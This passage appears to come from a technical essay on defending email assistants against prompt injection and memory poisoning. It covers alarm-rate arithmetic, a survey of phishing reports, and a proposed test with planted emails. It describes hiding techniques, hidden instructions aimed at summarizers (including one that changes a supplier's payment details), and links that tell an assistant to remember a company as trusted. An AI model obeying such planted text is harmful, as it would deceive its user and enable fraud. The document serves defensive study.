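Suppose that 1 email in 10,000 carries planted text, that the comparison detects 95% of those, and that 5% of honest emails diverge enough to raise an alarm. All three figures are assumptions. Among 10,000 emails, the comparison flags the planted one 95% of the time, and it flags about 500 of the 9,999 honest ones. About 1 alarm in 527 is real. As a formula, the share of alarms that are real is

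pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of emails with planted text, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of honest emails that diverge. The first two assumptions stay the same in this table, and the last column is for someone who receives 60 emails a day:

| Honest emails that diverge (assumed) | Real alarms | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 12 | 22 |
| 1% | 1 in 106 | 219 |
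| 5% | 1 in 527 | 1,095 |
| 30% | 1 in 3,159 | about 6,570 |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% barely helps, because it raises the share of real alarms only from 1 in 527 to 1 in 501. For half of the alarms to be real, the two versions could disagree in only about one honest email in 10,500.

The assumed rate of attacks may be too high. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive, which confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about 1 in 124,000. The search used known phrases, so it will have missed some, and the rate in emails may differ. But if planted emails were that rare, only about 1 alarm in 6,500 would be real.

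Blocking every email whose two versions disagree is impractical at these rates. The filter would hold back about 500 honest emails for each attack it stopped, and users would soon switch it off.

Withholding only the text that the recipient can't see does far less harm, because the software delivers all 500 emails and doesn't have to decide which one is the attack. The model reads what the recipient can read, and the assistant loses a stub, some reworded sentences or an out-of-date footer. Suppose that 10 of the 500 emails contained a useful fact that appeared nowhere on the screen. At 60 emails a day, the assistant would miss 10 facts in five and a half months, and the user wouldn't have seen them either. Mistakes in extracting the displayed text do more harm, but how often they happen depends on the extraction rules, not on how rare attacks are.

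Frequent disagreements in honest emails are also a problem for notices to the user, who would soon ignore three a day. A developer could reserve notices for conflicts over an amount, a date or an account number. If 0.1% of honest emails contained such a conflict, the user would get about 22 false notices a year. But the supplier's thirty words don't conflict with anything in the invoice, so the assistant would leave them out of its notes without telling the user.

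### What attackers hide, and whom they hide it from

Figueroa's false Gemini warning, Gibney's summarizer test and the memory experiments by Zhang and colleagues are all demonstrations, in which researchers wrote the emails. Evidence of what attackers send comes mainly from companies that filter mail. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes a phishing campaign with a retail theme. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, covers research that the same company published on 7 October. Bertiger and Wescott analysed two phishing emails for Sublime Security. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on links in email traffic that try to change what an assistant remembers. The table adds Microsoft's September report on invisible characters and the web study:

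| Report | What the researchers counted | What the senders hid | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda, July 2026 | Over a million phishing emails since April | Harmless stories and project notes | Filters, including ones that use language models |
| Bertiger and Wescott | Two sample emails | A shoe company's newsletter and a romance novel | Filters |
| Microsoft, September 2026 | Up to 2.37 million emails a day | Single invisible characters inside words | Filters |
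| Mascellino, October 2026 | One campaign of undisclosed size | An instruction to an assistant | The assistant's summary |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 60 days | Prompts inside link addresses | Assistant memory |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 web pages | 87% of the instructions | Mostly crawlers and scrapers |

Most of the hidden text in these emails would be useless to an attacker trying to plant a memory. If an assistant read the romance novel under the fake health insurance notice, it might save a note about two people called Nora and Elias discussing a planning guide. The extraction rules described earlier would have removed the novel anyway, because its pale blue text is almost identical to the background. The two colours score about 0.04 on Rspamd's colour formula, under the 0.1 limit.

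Barracuda found senders hiding text in several ways within one email. The senders cropped the text to nothing, gave it no height and indented it by minus 9,999 pixels, so that it would stay hidden if a security tool undid one of these methods. The extra methods make the text easier to catch for a pipeline that only has to recognise one sign of hiding.

Microsoft's September report gives a real example of the alarm problem. Its researchers wrote a search rule for the invisible "tag" characters to find hidden instructions for AI systems. The first version repeatedly matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After they excluded these, most of the remaining matches came from security products, mailbox providers and researchers testing the trick. Then the phishing campaign described earlier raised the daily count from about 21,000 on 8 February to more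 than 1.3 million on 9 February, and none of the emails the researchers sampled contained an instruction to an assistant.

Bertiger and Wescott say they seldom see prompt injection "in headline form". They put it at less than 1%, but don't say whether that is a share of all email, malicious email or prompt injections. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reported the figure as a share of traffic and applied it to hidden-text attacks generally, which they didn't claim. Bertiger and Wescott called attacks on assistants that manage mailboxes mostly proof of concept, and expected few real ones until such assistants became normal.

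This appears to be changing. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported benign-looking emails containing malicious prompts aimed at AI assistants. In the October 2026 campaign that Mascellino describes, the email gave the recipient a password-protected attachment and its password. A hidden prompt could make the recipient's assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. The sender also put the same address in the From and To lines. An assistant that trusted anything under its user's own address would have trusted this email, which is another reason to accept only sent mail as the user's words.

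Barracuda also gave the example of an invoice with a hidden instruction for the summarizing AI to add a fake priority action that changed the supplier's payment details. This is the nearest real counterpart to the supplier's invoice, though it used an instruction and targeted a summary. Barracuda advises having a person approve payments and changes to supplier details.

Microsoft's February report is the only one in the table about memory. Microsoft found companies putting prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of a page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were all real businesses, and Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that marketers can add to a website. The figure of 50 is the number of different prompts. Microsoft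 doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the claim, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

The prompt in these emails sat in the link's address, so nobody needed to hide text in the body. A user could see the prompt by hovering over the link, and it reached the assistant only after a click. Choosing the right version of the email therefore doesn't help. Confirmation can also fail if the software exempts whatever the user typed, because the link puts the prompt in the box where users type. The software has to distinguish text the user typed from text a link filled in. Assistants that read the plain-text part have a smaller problem too. Link addresses appear in full there, so the model could read the prompt without anyone clicking.

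Instructions planted in web pages are usually hidden. About 70% of those that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in places a browser never displays, such as comments and the headers a web server sends with a page. The rest were in ordinary page elements, and of those the researchers could still find and test, 2,703 were hidden and 236 (8%) were visible. But the search used 3,963 known phrases, most of them variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions. It would have missed a routine remark in a page's footer, so the 87% in the table is the share hidden among fairly crude attempts.

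Frequent hiding also doesn't prove that the attacks need it, since the emails that Zhang and colleagues used to plant false memories apparently hid nothing. Hiding mainly protects the attacker from a recipient who opens the message, and a recipient who relies on summaries may never do that. The gain from removing hidden text therefore depends on how attackers respond:

R = h·rₕ + (1 − h)·rᵥ

Here R is the share of attacks that plant a memory, h is the share of attackers who hide their text, and rₕ and rᵥ are the success rates of hidden and visible text. If both rates are 60% and 87% of attackers hide their text, as on the web, removing all hidden text cuts R from 60% to 7.8%. If half of the attackers who hid their text then put their claim in the visible footer instead, R rises back to about 34%. Some of them will probably switch, since it takes no extra effort.

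### One set of emails for all four views

An experiment could replace most of these assumptions, and the web study is a good model for it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 planted prompts, gave the pages to 13 models in four forms, and asked for a summary each time, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the prompt in 3.9% of runs when the page's tags were stripped, but in 1.1% when they received the HTML. Failed runs account for part of that difference, since 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in errors, which the researchers attribute to pages too long for some models. A test on email should therefore count failed runs separately.

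The test needs honest mail from volunteers, including newsletters, invoices, invitations, replies and forwards. The Enron emails that Abdelnabi and colleagues used are unsuitable because they date from around 2000, before most of today's HTML marketing. If the true rate of divergence is near 5%, about 1,825 independent emails would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point, and 2,000 would leave a small margin. Emails from one sender resemble each other, so the volunteers should supply mail from many senders. The researchers should report the rate under several definitions: a near-total mismatch, any sentence found only in the unseen version, and a conflict over a number or date.

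They also need planted emails, made from 100 false claims with each claim placed in five positions:

- in the plain-text part only;
- hidden in the HTML part;
- hidden in the HTML part and repeated in the plain text;
- displayed in the footer;
- displayed inside a false quotation.

This gives 500 planted emails. Half of the claims should include an instruction to save them, and half should read as routine remarks. Each claim has the same wording in every position, so the researchers can separate the effect of hiding from the effect of the instruction, which Gibney's test couldn't do.

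Three of the four views determine what the model reads, and the fourth, confirmation, determines what the software stores. The researchers should therefore test each way of reading, plus a baseline that joins every part of the email, with both free storage and confirmation. These eight combinations need only three sets of runs, because the comparison view gives the model the same displayed text as the HTML view, and the researchers can apply each storage rule afterwards to the notes the model proposed. With 2,500 emails and three models, that makes 22,500 runs.

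| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Planted memories stored | The share of planted emails after which the notes state the false claim as the assistant's own knowledge, with a separate figure for each position |
| True facts lost | The share of facts, listed by the volunteers beforehand, that the assistant can't supply in a new session |
| User prompts | Confirmation requests and notices per 100 honest emails, counted separately |

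Confirmation is the hardest part to test, because the result depends on people. A simulated user who declines everything would make it look perfect. Real volunteers would also behave unnaturally if one email in five contained planted text, as in this collection, because they would learn to expect it. A better test would have volunteers review their own assistant's proposed notes for several weeks, with one false note among several hundred genuine ones. To use assumed figures again, if the model proposes a note from 60% of the planted emails and volunteers accept 30% of those notes, the attacks succeed 18% of the time.

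A second team should then rewrite the planted emails knowing exactly how each pipeline works, since Pulipaka and colleagues saw one defence lose most of its value when attackers adapted to it. If the rewritten emails succeed mainly through footers and quotations, the developer should work further on confirmation. If they succeed through hidden spans that the rules missed, the developer should improve the extraction. A small developer can reasonably leave out the comparison if the assistant stores as many falsehoods with it as when reading the displayed text alone, and users have to dismiss extra notices.
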